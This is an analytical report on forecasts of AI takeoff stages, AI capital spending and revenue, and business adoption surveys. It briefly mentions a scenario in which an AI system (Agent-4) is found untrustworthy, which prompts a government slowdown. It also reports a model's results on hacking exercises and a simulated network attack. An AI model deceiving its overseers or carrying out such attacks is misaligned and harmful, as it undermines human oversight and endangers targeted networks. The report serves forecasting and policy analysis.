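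Since August, these dates have been explicitly conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. The team thinks this is more informative than guessing how much governments might slow things down. The forecasts can therefore show how soon companies might automate research if left alone, but not whether a national security stage will come first, since a state that stepped in early and slowed the work would not make them wrong.

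### Longer product phases and a planned slowdown

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* (2025), a sketch that Romeo Dean, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, produced in three days, puts the takeoff about five years later than *AI 2027* did. Companies therefore have several more years of selling AI before it can do their research for them. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* (2025) follows AI's effects on office work and robotics into the 2030s. In Laine's story, AI companies are still choosing their own strategies as superintelligence and robots arrive, so the commercial stage overlaps with the superintelligence stage.

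A longer product phase would give officials more time to see the technology coming, which would favour Aschenbrenner's order. But in that time they could also get used to it, buy it from several suppliers and write ordinary rules for it, so that a crash programme never seems necessary.

Kokotajlo's group has since written a scenario in which governments act early. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" as part of a deal among the major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries keep developing AI, but slowly. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, told Axios that the plan would stretch a change that might otherwise take a year over perhaps a decade. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo argued that the extra years would allow time to make the systems safe.

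Plan A is advice. Kokotajlo said on a Lawfare podcast that it is deliberately optimistic about governments and assumes they do what his team recommends, so it is little evidence of how likely early intervention is. It does give governments a role missing from Aschenbrenner's account, where the government steps in to reach superintelligence before its rivals. In Plan A, governments step in to make sure nobody reaches it quickly.

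### Ladders of capability

Some of the best-known stage schemes leave out governments. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a five-level scale of AI. From lowest to highest, the levels are chatbots, which can hold a conversation; reasoners, which solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate; agents, which can act on a user's behalf for days; innovators, which can help to invent things; and organisations, which can do the work of a whole company. OpenAI told staff that it was on the first level and close to the second.

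Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a more formal scale the year before in *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), rating a system by how well it performs and how wide a range of tasks it can handle. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" system is better than 90% of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" system is better than 99%. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone, and if it does so across a wide range of cognitive tasks, the researchers call it artificial superintelligence.

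The DeepMind scale rates narrow and general systems separately, so AI can be at several levels at once. In 2023 the researchers rated AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman at its narrow task, and ChatGPT as only emerging in general ability. AI had therefore reached superhuman performance in one field before competent performance across many, which a single scale from weak AI to superintelligence would not show.

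A ladder can help test the final step of the three-stage claim by providing a way to tell whether superintelligence has arrived. The DeepMind scale sets a demanding standard for this. A ladder can also help with the order of capabilities. OpenAI's, for instance, puts agents before innovators, and in *AI 2027* coding agents come first and then make automated research possible.

Like the popular levels of AI, neither ladder shows who is paying. Morris and colleagues also rate what a system can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, so an unreleased model could reach the top level and wide use would not raise a model's rating. OpenAI's ladder is more commercial, since chatbots, reasoners and agents are all products the company could sell, but a model could move up a level with no change in its owner or funding.

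We also can't tell from the milestones whether the stages are separate, because a model that improves smoothly will still reach each milestone on a particular day.

### The accounts side by side

When the state steps in depends largely on what prompts officials to act. If they act on a forecast, as in Aschenbrenner's account and Plan A, they can step in before superintelligence is close. In *AI 2027*, US officials act only after a theft, a frightening briefing and a leak, and by then AI is already speeding up its own development.

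| Account | Who pays | When the state enters | What triggers its entry | Relative to the step to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* | Companies, then companies and Congress together | Between late 2026 and 2028 | Consensus that AGI is close, alarming demonstrations, possibly Chinese spying | Before, or during if officials are late |
| *AI 2027*, United States, race ending | Mainly companies, with defence contracts | Contracts in late 2026, fuller involvement from May 2027, joint oversight in October | The stolen model, the Agent-3 briefing and the leaked memo | During |
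| *AI 2027*, United States, slowdown ending | Companies, with the leading projects combined | As above, then consolidation in late 2027 | Evidence that Agent-4 can't be trusted | During, with superintelligence in 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, China | Companies and the state | Mid-2026 | Fear of losing the race, with too few chips | Before |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Companies in several countries | Early, through an international deal | Governments accept the case for slowing down | Before, in order to delay it |

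## Has commercial revenue financed the build-out as forecast?

In all of these accounts, companies fund AI development at first, whoever takes charge later. They therefore have to raise enough money during the commercial stage to last until a state steps in or AI begins to improve itself.

Sales of AI products, together with the sales that investors expect, bring in capital. Companies spend it on chips and data centres, and the extra computing power makes the products better, so they sell more. Aschenbrenner calls the boom "investment-led" because companies order chips long before the models trained on them can earn anything. He estimates that the GPT-4 cluster cost about $500 million, which the reported AI revenue of Microsoft and OpenAI soon exceeded. He expected the 2024 clusters, which cost billions, to pay off in the same way. As long as each order pays off, investment can keep growing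 faster than revenue.

### Where the money comes from

The largest source of money for the build-out is the older businesses of four companies: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Advertising, shopping, software and cloud computing bring in more cash than they cost to run, and what remains after capital expenditure (capex) is free cash flow. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' accounts, put their combined free cash flow at $62 billion for the 12 months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

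In the third quarter, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each spent more than their operations brought in, by a total of about $45 billion. A year earlier they had a combined surplus of $36 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. It was Meta's first quarterly shortfall since it listed its shares in 2012. Microsoft, the fourth company, had a surplus of $18.6 billion.

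AI developers have relied more on equity (selling shares in themselves). Anthropic has raised about $141 billion, according to the reading of its S-1 (the prospectus a US company files before listing its shares) in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). The big companies have now turned to investors too. Meta is seeking up to $95 billion in its largest-ever equity fundraising, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Some of this capital is not strictly private. The backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture, include MGX, an investment company with ties to the government of Abu Dhabi, according to Otto's *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (2026).

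Debt has grown quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Companies also finance the build-out through leases, which are not counted in bond sales. Meta will pay 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, then rent them from 2028 and 2029. SpaceX, which now owns the developer of the Grok models, has agreed a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers.

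Suppliers also help their customers pay for AI chips. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which make the chips, are backing a share sale by Meta, a large buyer.

Companies can build for a time on revenue they expect but have not yet earned, partly because their accounts spread the cost of equipment over several years. Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over six. A company that did this with $60 billion of servers would spend the cash at once, but its profit would fall by only $10 billion a year. This is how seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, could report a combined profit of $142 billion for the quarter in which those three had negative free cash flow.

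Contracts further lengthen the time between spending and the revenue meant to cover it. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI projected revenue of $100 billion for 2028, and its new deals with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom implied spending of roughly $1.3 trillion within a decade, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon put the total at about $1.4 trillion over eight years (Bort, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI has $20B ARR*). That averages $175 billion a year, while OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion. Suppliers who build on such a contract are in effect lending against forecast revenue. Epoch AI thought OpenAI would at least have to scale back its plans if revenue fell short.

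### Capital spending

The four companies spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024, judging from Fitzgerald's comparison of that year with their latest quarter. A Financial Times tally, reported by Tom's Hardware, puts their 2025 spending at about $410 billion, well above the $320 billion they had planned early that year. After their first-quarter results in 2026, their plans for that year totaled about $725 billion.

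Those plans were lower at the start of the year and have barely changed since the summer. The figures below are company guidance collected by Fitzgerald, except Microsoft's January figure, which is an estimate.

| 2026 capex, $ billion | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more | 175 | 170 |
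| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Microsoft cut its figure in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it wanted less.

In the third quarter of 2026 the four spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times reports $207 billion. Almost all of the difference is equipment that Amazon holds under finance leases, which Fitzgerald counts. Both totals include some non-AI spending. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), which itself runs plenty of ordinary computing.

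All four expect to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a trillion dollars is likely unless the industry slows itself down, and Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion.

### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

Revenue is harder to pin down than capex because neither of the two largest independent developers has been a listed company that publishes quarterly accounts. Most of their run rates come from people who spoke to reporters. OODA Loop's *OpenAI on track to hit $2bn revenue milestone as growth rockets* (2024) attributes the $2 billion from which Aschenbrenner started to two people with knowledge of OpenAI's finances. *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue as enterprise demand surges* (Cygnus, 2026) relays a figure for February 2026 from one such person. Two research firms fill some of the gaps, Sacra in *OpenAI* (2026) and Epoch AI in *An update on AI's most important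 number* (2026).

| Date | OpenAI run rate | Anthropic run rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | $2 billion | | Unnamed people (OODA Loop) |
| End of 2024 | $6 billion | $1 billion | Research firms (Sacra and Epoch AI) |
| August 2025 | $13 billion | | Research firm (Epoch AI) |
| End of 2025 | Above $20 billion | $9 billion | Altman's forecast that November; Epoch AI for Anthropic |
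| February 2026 | About $25 billion | | Unnamed person (Cygnus) |
| End of July 2026 | | Over $65 billion | Press report, unconfirmed |
| August 2026 | Over $40 billion | | Research firm (Epoch AI) |
| Late September 2026 | Near $70 billion | | Unnamed sources (Axios) |

The last OpenAI figure needs caution because it would mean growth of about three-quarters in six or seven weeks. Axios also reported it as annual recurring revenue, which not all companies calculate the same way as a run rate.

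Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, gives firmer revenue figures than were previously available. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion and that the filing still left the current run rate blank.

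These accounts fit the leaks reasonably well. Second-quarter revenue averaged $3.9 billion a month, and a run rate of $65 billion at the end of July equals $5.4 billion a month, which is plausible for a company that had more than doubled its quarterly sales since the winter. OpenAI's numbers are harder to reconcile. Sacra puts its second-quarter revenue at $6.7 billion, or $2.2 billion a month, while a run rate of $40 billion in July equals $3.3 billion a month. Sales may have grown by half that quickly, but both figures come from outside the company.

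### Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast

Aschenbrenner's rule was that AI revenue would double every six months from $2 billion in February 2024. The end of July 2026 is 29 months after the end of that February, which is time for 4.83 doublings:

$2 billion × 2^(29/6) ≈ $57 billion

Anthropic's $65 billion is above the line and OpenAI's $40 billion is below it. Together they total $105 billion, nearly twice what the rule gives.

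The result depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI reached $2 billion in December 2023, but the press didn't report it until February. Doubling every six months from December gives about $72 billion by the end of July 2026, more than either company had. If, as reported, OpenAI went from $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion that December, its revenue was doubling every four months, a pace that would have given some $430 billion by July 2026. So the six-month rule did well partly because Aschenbrenner dated one of his two data points by its newspaper report.

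His better-known milestone was for "a big tech company (Google, Microsoft, Meta, etc.)" to reach a run rate of $100 billion from AI by mid-2026. The combined $105 billion, besides coming a few weeks late, doesn't meet this milestone because he meant one established company.

On that reading, there is no evidence that any company reached the milestone by mid-2026. Microsoft's AI run rate of $13 billion dates from January 2025, which is too early to test it. Cloud revenue is a rough guide to what has happened since, although cloud businesses also sell ordinary storage and computing. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 103% more than a year before, and Microsoft's Azure took in $33.2 billion, up 48%. Google Cloud's increase over the year is about $62 billion when annualized. Some of that is not AI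 revenue, and Google already had some AI revenue the year before, so the figure can show only that the company is near the milestone. Adding cloud sales to Anthropic's would also count some money twice, because Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and much of that went to the cloud companies.

Anthropic is the company closest to the target, at about $81 billion in October. Aschenbrenner had pictured Microsoft selling a $100-a-month assistant to a third of its Office subscribers. Instead, Anthropic, which was founded in 2021 and rents its computing from the large technology companies, found the customers first. Those larger companies earn money from AI largely by renting out computing.

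### His investment forecast

Aschenbrenner's investment figures have held up better. He estimated that worldwide AI investment would be about $150 billion in 2024 and about $500 billion in 2026. The four companies' $250 billion provides only a rough check on the 2024 estimate, because it included a lot of non-AI spending. If 70% of the $720–740 billion they plan to invest in 2026 goes to AI, the four alone will exceed $500 billion, before counting Oracle, the Chinese companies or SpaceX, which plans to invest $88 billion this year. He also expected AI investment to exceed $1 trillion a year by 2027, which now looks like a typical analyst's forecast.

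Part of the rise in capex comes from much higher memory chip prices and higher construction costs, so a dollar of capex in 2026 buys less computing than he would have assumed. Spending is on his schedule, but computing capacity may be somewhat behind it.

He got the order of events within the loop wrong. He thought a $100 billion run rate would persuade the big companies to go "all out" and invest hundreds of billions each. Amazon is investing $220 billion this year and Alphabet about $200 billion, though neither has reported such a run rate.

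### Will customers repay the spending?

The venture investor David Cahn made the best-known sceptical calculation, which estimates how much end customers must eventually pay to justify one year of capex. He starts with Nvidia's data-centre revenue at its expected year-end pace and doubles it, because chips are about half the cost of a data centre. He doubles it again because the cloud company and the AI company together need a margin of about 50%. Cahn (2026), in *AI's $1.5T Question*, put the result at $1.5 trillion for 2026, up from $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. He gets the same figure by doubling the roughly $750 billion that the large cloud companies are expected to spend on data centres in 2026.

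The $1.5 trillion requirement covers the whole life of the equipment, so comparing it with a single year's AI sales overstates the gap. Over the six years that Alphabet expects a server to last, it comes to $250 billion a year. However, each year's spending adds a new requirement. Cahn's running total since ChatGPT's release is about $3 trillion, or roughly $500 billion a year on the same six-year basis.

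OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined revenue run rate of $105 billion in August. If it doubled every six months, it would reach $500 billion in a little over a year, but by then a trillion dollars of new capex in 2027 would have added another $330 billion a year to the target. AI sales by Google, Microsoft and many smaller firms narrow the gap, as does the fact that data-centre buildings last longer than servers, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

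A rough check against Anthropic's accounts suggests that the margin in Cahn's second doubling isn't excessive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure, and its suppliers' profit comes out of that spending.

Some reply with a much larger number, Otto's forecast that the AI-related revenue of 58 listed American companies will reach $1.35 trillion in 2026. But most of the growth comes from a few large companies, above all Nvidia. Nvidia's revenue is a cost to the companies that buy its chips for the build-out, so it can't also be the income that repays them.

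Cahn has softened his view. He writes that AI coding offers a clearer path to earning the money back than existed when he began, and that Anthropic's growth should leave people "in awe". But he still thinks the industry needs another breakthrough product on the scale of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

The S-1 supports the optimists about Anthropic's own business. The company's reported half-year loss of $80.7 billion is misleading because $72.4 billion of it is an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar instruments. These are debts that turn into shares, and the shares Anthropic owed became more valuable as the company did. The half-year operating loss was $693 million, and in the second quarter Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million. Computing costs grew much more slowly than sales. The company still held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments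 in June, so it has spent little of what investors gave it.

Anthropic is therefore solvent today, but it is still unclear whether the data centres will pay for themselves. Other companies are building them, and Anthropic has promised to rent a great deal of capacity. The contracts named in the S-1 add up to about $637 billion by Kahawatungu's count, while Mowshowitz puts all its commitments at roughly $800 billion. These totals equal eight to ten years of revenue at October's run rate. Anthropic warns investors that its growth may not last and that it may need more money sooner than expected. Mowshowitz notes that growth already slowed in the third quarter.

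### Circular financing

A second doubt concerns who the customers are. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a cloud company that spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and the cloud company $10 billion of capex, though no outside customer has yet paid for anything. SiliconANGLE's *The token economy* (2026) describes deals of this sort. It also describes AI developers that commit to paying for computing capacity and then use those commitments to raise the money. A familiar comparison is fibre-optic cable. By Aschenbrenner's figures, telecoms companies invested nearly $1 trillion in today's money between 1996 and 2001. Many of the companies that built the internet's cables lost their investors' capital, even though the internet did change the world.

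SiliconANGLE argues that AI capacity, unlike the fibre of 1999, sells out to customers with revenue before it is switched on. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, similarly says AWS customers use new capacity almost as fast as it arrives. But if AI developers pay for that capacity with investors' money, full data centres show only that investors are still willing to fund them. This is less of a concern than it was in 2024, because Anthropic now covers nearly all its operating costs from sales. OpenAI has larger commitments and no comparable public accounts.

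Shareholders have started to question whether commercial revenue is financing the build-out as forecast. The big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value after their third-quarter results. Alphabet, which had negative cash flow and slower growth in its search business, fell 13%, while Microsoft, whose cash flow was still positive, barely moved. In August, Otto judged that the largest companies' balance sheets had room for more investment. That is probably still true, but three of the four have since reported negative cash flow for the third quarter.

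### Cheap models or the best ones

Even if AI sells well, the revenue might not pay for frontier development. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points to uncertainty over how much of the market "good enough" commoditised AI will take. A firm that wants software to sort invoices has little reason to pay for a model that can do research mathematics. If most customers are like that firm, they will use cheap models, many of them free to download, and frontier developers will need other funding for their next large training runs.

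SiliconANGLE describes the defining contest of 2026 as a cost war. Agents make hundreds of model calls for a single task, so they are economical only if each call is cheap. Every company it profiles is trying to lower the price of what it sells, but investors value them all as if their revenue will keep compounding. Their revenue can keep growing only if use grows faster than prices fall.

So far, customers have spent far more on OpenAI and Anthropic than on hosted open models. SiliconANGLE reports that revenue from running open models for customers has passed $1 billion, about a hundredth of the two companies' combined run rate. This figure understates how much people use open models, because firms that run one on their own machines pay its developer nothing, but unpaid use doesn't help finance the build-out. Anthropic's customers from a year ago now pay it about nine times as much as they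 did then. In Mowshowitz's reading of its S-1, Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to build better ones, and the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so.

CNAS describes another market, in which a company uses AI internally and earns from it indirectly, for example by targeting advertisements better. Meta can justify a lot of capital spending this way without selling a model. Such a company needs a model that improves its own business, not necessarily the most capable model in the world.

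The executives who spend the most don't present their spending as a race to superintelligence. Fitzgerald found no mention of "superintelligence" in Amazon's or Alphabet's third-quarter remarks. Jassy spoke of AWS reaching a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. He admitted that it would be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but said, "We can fund this plan."

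### Private money without the state

Up to the end of 2026, companies have financed the first stage, as Aschenbrenner and other forecasters expected. He estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about $100 billion a year at their peak, in today's money. Four companies now spend about $200 billion a quarter, and public funding for frontier AI has been small by comparison. The most recent cut to a company's spending guidance was due to late deliveries, and SiliconANGLE concluded in July that builders were limited by speed rather than capital.

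Commercial revenue from AI has financed only part of the build-out. This year's capital spending is about seven times the revenue run rate that OpenAI and Anthropic had in August. Profits from search, advertising, shopping and office software have covered most of the difference, and investors have increasingly supplied the rest. Because the commercial stage has relied on older businesses as much as on AI products, it is sturdier than if it depended on chatbots alone, but shareholders in those businesses also have a say in how long it lasts.

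Financing will be harder in 2027, when Bank of America estimates that the big cloud companies will spend $163 billion more than their operations bring in. If investors refuse to cover such a gap, the build-out will most likely be smaller. Aschenbrenner thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough for AGI. That is less than half of what Amazon is spending this year, so even a much smaller private effort might reach AGI.

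A funding crisis could also bring in the government in a way his account leaves out. CNAS warns that one AI provider could become too big to fail. A state that rescued such a company might become a leading funder of frontier AI because of a debt problem, and only afterwards give security reasons.

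## How widely is commercial AI used, and does slow spread break the sequence?

Revenue measures how much customers pay for AI, but not how many firms use it or how much it has changed their work. Aschenbrenner's account doesn't need every firm to adopt AI, since a few years of strong sales can be enough for developers to reach the next step. The researchers who regard AI as an ordinary technology think its effects depend almost entirely on adoption, however fast the models improve.

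### How many people and firms use AI

The largest figures for AI use are counts of users. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. A weekly user may have written software with it for five days or asked it for one recipe, so the figure is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

For American firms, the best source is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services". By that measure, adoption rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington policy institute. A bakery that used a chatbot to write its advertisements or sort its tax records could honestly answer no. The Bureau then changed the wording to "any business function", and the rate was 17.3%. Most of this apparent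 rise of almost three-quarters in two months comes from the new question.

Under the new wording, growth has been steady and fairly slow. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In August, the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported a rise from 18% to 22% over eight months. Firms seem to predict their own AI use well. According to a Federal Reserve note (2026), about 9% expected at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and the actual rate matched that by the end of June.

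AI use varies widely by industry and firm size. In the two weeks to 3 May, 39.7% of firms in the information sector used AI, against about 14% in retail, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but not significantly among smaller ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The weighted share is higher because large firms adopt more. Among firms that used AI, 57% used it in only one to three of the 15 business functions the Bureau asked about.

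The consultancy McKinsey finds much wider use of AI than the Census Bureau does. In *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report that nearly nine in ten respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI in at least one function. The sample explains much of the difference. About a third of McKinsey's 1,719 respondents work at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, while the Census Bureau counts each firm once, whatever its size.

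| Survey and date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | Firms using AI in producing goods or services | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | Firms using AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| Census Bureau, period to 3 May 2026 | Same question | 19.8% |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
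| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation is scaling AI agents, revenue of $1 billion or more | 40%, up from 27% in 2025 |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Same question, smaller organisations | 22%, unchanged |
| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | Respondents who credit AI with any effect on operating profit | 37%, about the same as in 2025 |

"Scaling" here means that an organisation has gone beyond experiments and pilots. McKinsey told respondents to count a system as an agent only if it can plan and carry out several steps on its own. The 40% is a generous count because scaling agents in one function is enough to qualify. In any single function, such as IT or marketing, no more than 12% of all respondents reported scaling agents.

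The profit figure, which refers to earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), barely moved in a year when many large companies rolled out agents. The share of "high performers", who credit AI with at least 5% of EBIT and call its value significant, stayed at about 6%. Eight in ten people who use AI at work said it had made them more productive. Perhaps they overestimate the gain, or the time they save does not raise profits. Companies have also been poor at predicting AI's effect on jobs. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had.

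### More code, few more releases

AI agents have spread furthest in software, so it is a good place to look for gains to workers that don't reach their firms. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It combined their public activity with Microsoft's internal records of who used which AI tool and when.

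They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, because many current developers who appear not to use AI probably use it privately. The design isn't a randomised trial, and a developer might adopt a tool just as a busy project begins. So they also checked that the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

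By 2026 developers had used three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish a task unsupervised. The table shows the combined effect of all three on each step of making software. A commit is a saved bundle of related changes, a pull request is a set of changes submitted for colleagues to review and accept, and a release is a packaged version for users.

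| Step | Level after adoption, as a multiple of the level before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and his co-authors explain the gap with "weak links". AI writes code far faster, but people still have to review it, test it and decide what to ship, and those steps limit releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means AI's output can hardly replace that effort.

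A simplified version of their model shows how tight that limit is. Let X be the code that AI helps to produce, H the human effort spent on the next step, and Y the finished output, and give the two inputs equal weight. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, so does Y. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises Y to only 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it to just 1.26. The equal weights are illustrative, but any positive weights put a ceiling on Y.

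The number of new apps rose at varying speeds on the Apple, Google, Chrome and SourceForge marketplaces, but use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. A growing share failed to reach even a modest audience. The economists can't tell whether the apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

Their data leave out software that companies build for internal use, which may account for some of the missing output. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one piece of software that they could build themselves with coding agents. Software built this way benefits the company without appearing in GitHub releases or app stores.

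### The stages of a normal technology

In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that sets out its own sequence of stages for how any powerful technology spreads. The stages don't include a government project or superintelligence. Narayanan's slides of the same title, from a World Bank conference, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and something that slows it.

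| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers herding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
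| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

In this scheme, the Census survey measures early adoption, and McKinsey's question about profit comes closer to measuring adaptation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the last stage to take decades. They compare it with the electrification of factories, where owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned the building and the work around it. Early adoption can also be shallow. By Narayanan's figures, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points, assuming AI makes an hour of work about a quarter more productive.

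Slow adoption may delay the technology itself as well as its effects. Developers have already trained their models on most of what the internet offers, Narayanan argues, so AI must now "learn by doing", and it can do that only where people use it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. As Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, restates the point in Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may be unwilling to be test subjects. But Cotra thinks models might learn from simulations, or transfer skills between fields well enough to need much less practice in each one.

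Narayanan and Kapoor separate diffusion from deployment, which is when a company makes a feature available. In a September 2025 guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on a given day. They also dismiss the popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, because the number had apparently only doubled a year later. That example has aged badly, since growth resumed and ChatGPT had passed 800 million weekly users by the time Altman spoke, but their argument about depth of use has held up better.

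### Why superintelligence is missing

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis predicts that AI's effects will come slowly even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't leave out superintelligence on the assumption that progress will stop. In the guide, they write that readers who felt vindicated by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 in 2025 may have misunderstood the thesis, and that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

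In passages that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they object to the concept of "superintelligence", calling it slippery and saying it conflates capability with power. A system may be extremely good at tasks but lack the means to change the world around it, such as money, legal permission, equipment or other people's cooperation. Most limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They also think AI has little room to outperform trained people with good tools on most tasks. Vast computation helps in chess, but they think it doesn't help predict an election, because much of the uncertainty is irreducible.

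For the same reason, they don't regard self-improving AI as decisive. A company might automate all its research and still face hospitals that won't buy its products, regulators that won't approve them and workers who haven't learned to use them. But the guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved. Its account differs most from *AI 2027* on recursive self-improvement. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts superintelligence developed in relative isolation in a laboratory with progress that depends on constant exchange between research and use.

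*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that change may come slowly but denies that this makes AI normal, because AI could take thirty years to transform the economy and still do something no earlier technology did. This is a fair objection to the word "normal", though Narayanan and Kapoor say they mean only that people should treat AI as they treat other powerful general-purpose technologies. It is a weaker objection to their forecast about speed.

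### Slow firms, fast laboratories

Even if the surveys are right and most firms lag for years, the sequence from products to a government project to superintelligence could still go ahead, because its critical steps don't depend on most firms adopting AI. One model's test results may alarm a government, and a few hundred researchers at one company may use AI to speed up their work even if retailers don't use it.

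Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to outsiders in April 2026, shows how the alarm could arise. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, according to *Welcome to April 16, 2026* (2026) in The Innermost Loop, a newsletter by an enthusiast for rapid progress. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Officials could draw conclusions from these results before any firm had changed how it worked.

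In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI as Normal Technology*, write that their argument about slow effects on jobs does not carry over to misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Whether misuse does great harm depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They want governments to invest in resilience, meaning defences spread across society. They oppose what they call extraordinary measures, which are precautionary, restrict companies rather than the people who cause harm, or bypass normal lawmaking. They think a government that neglects resilience may be forced into such measures. The best-known theory of slow diffusion is therefore compatible with an early national security stage, though Kapoor and Narayanan would regret one.

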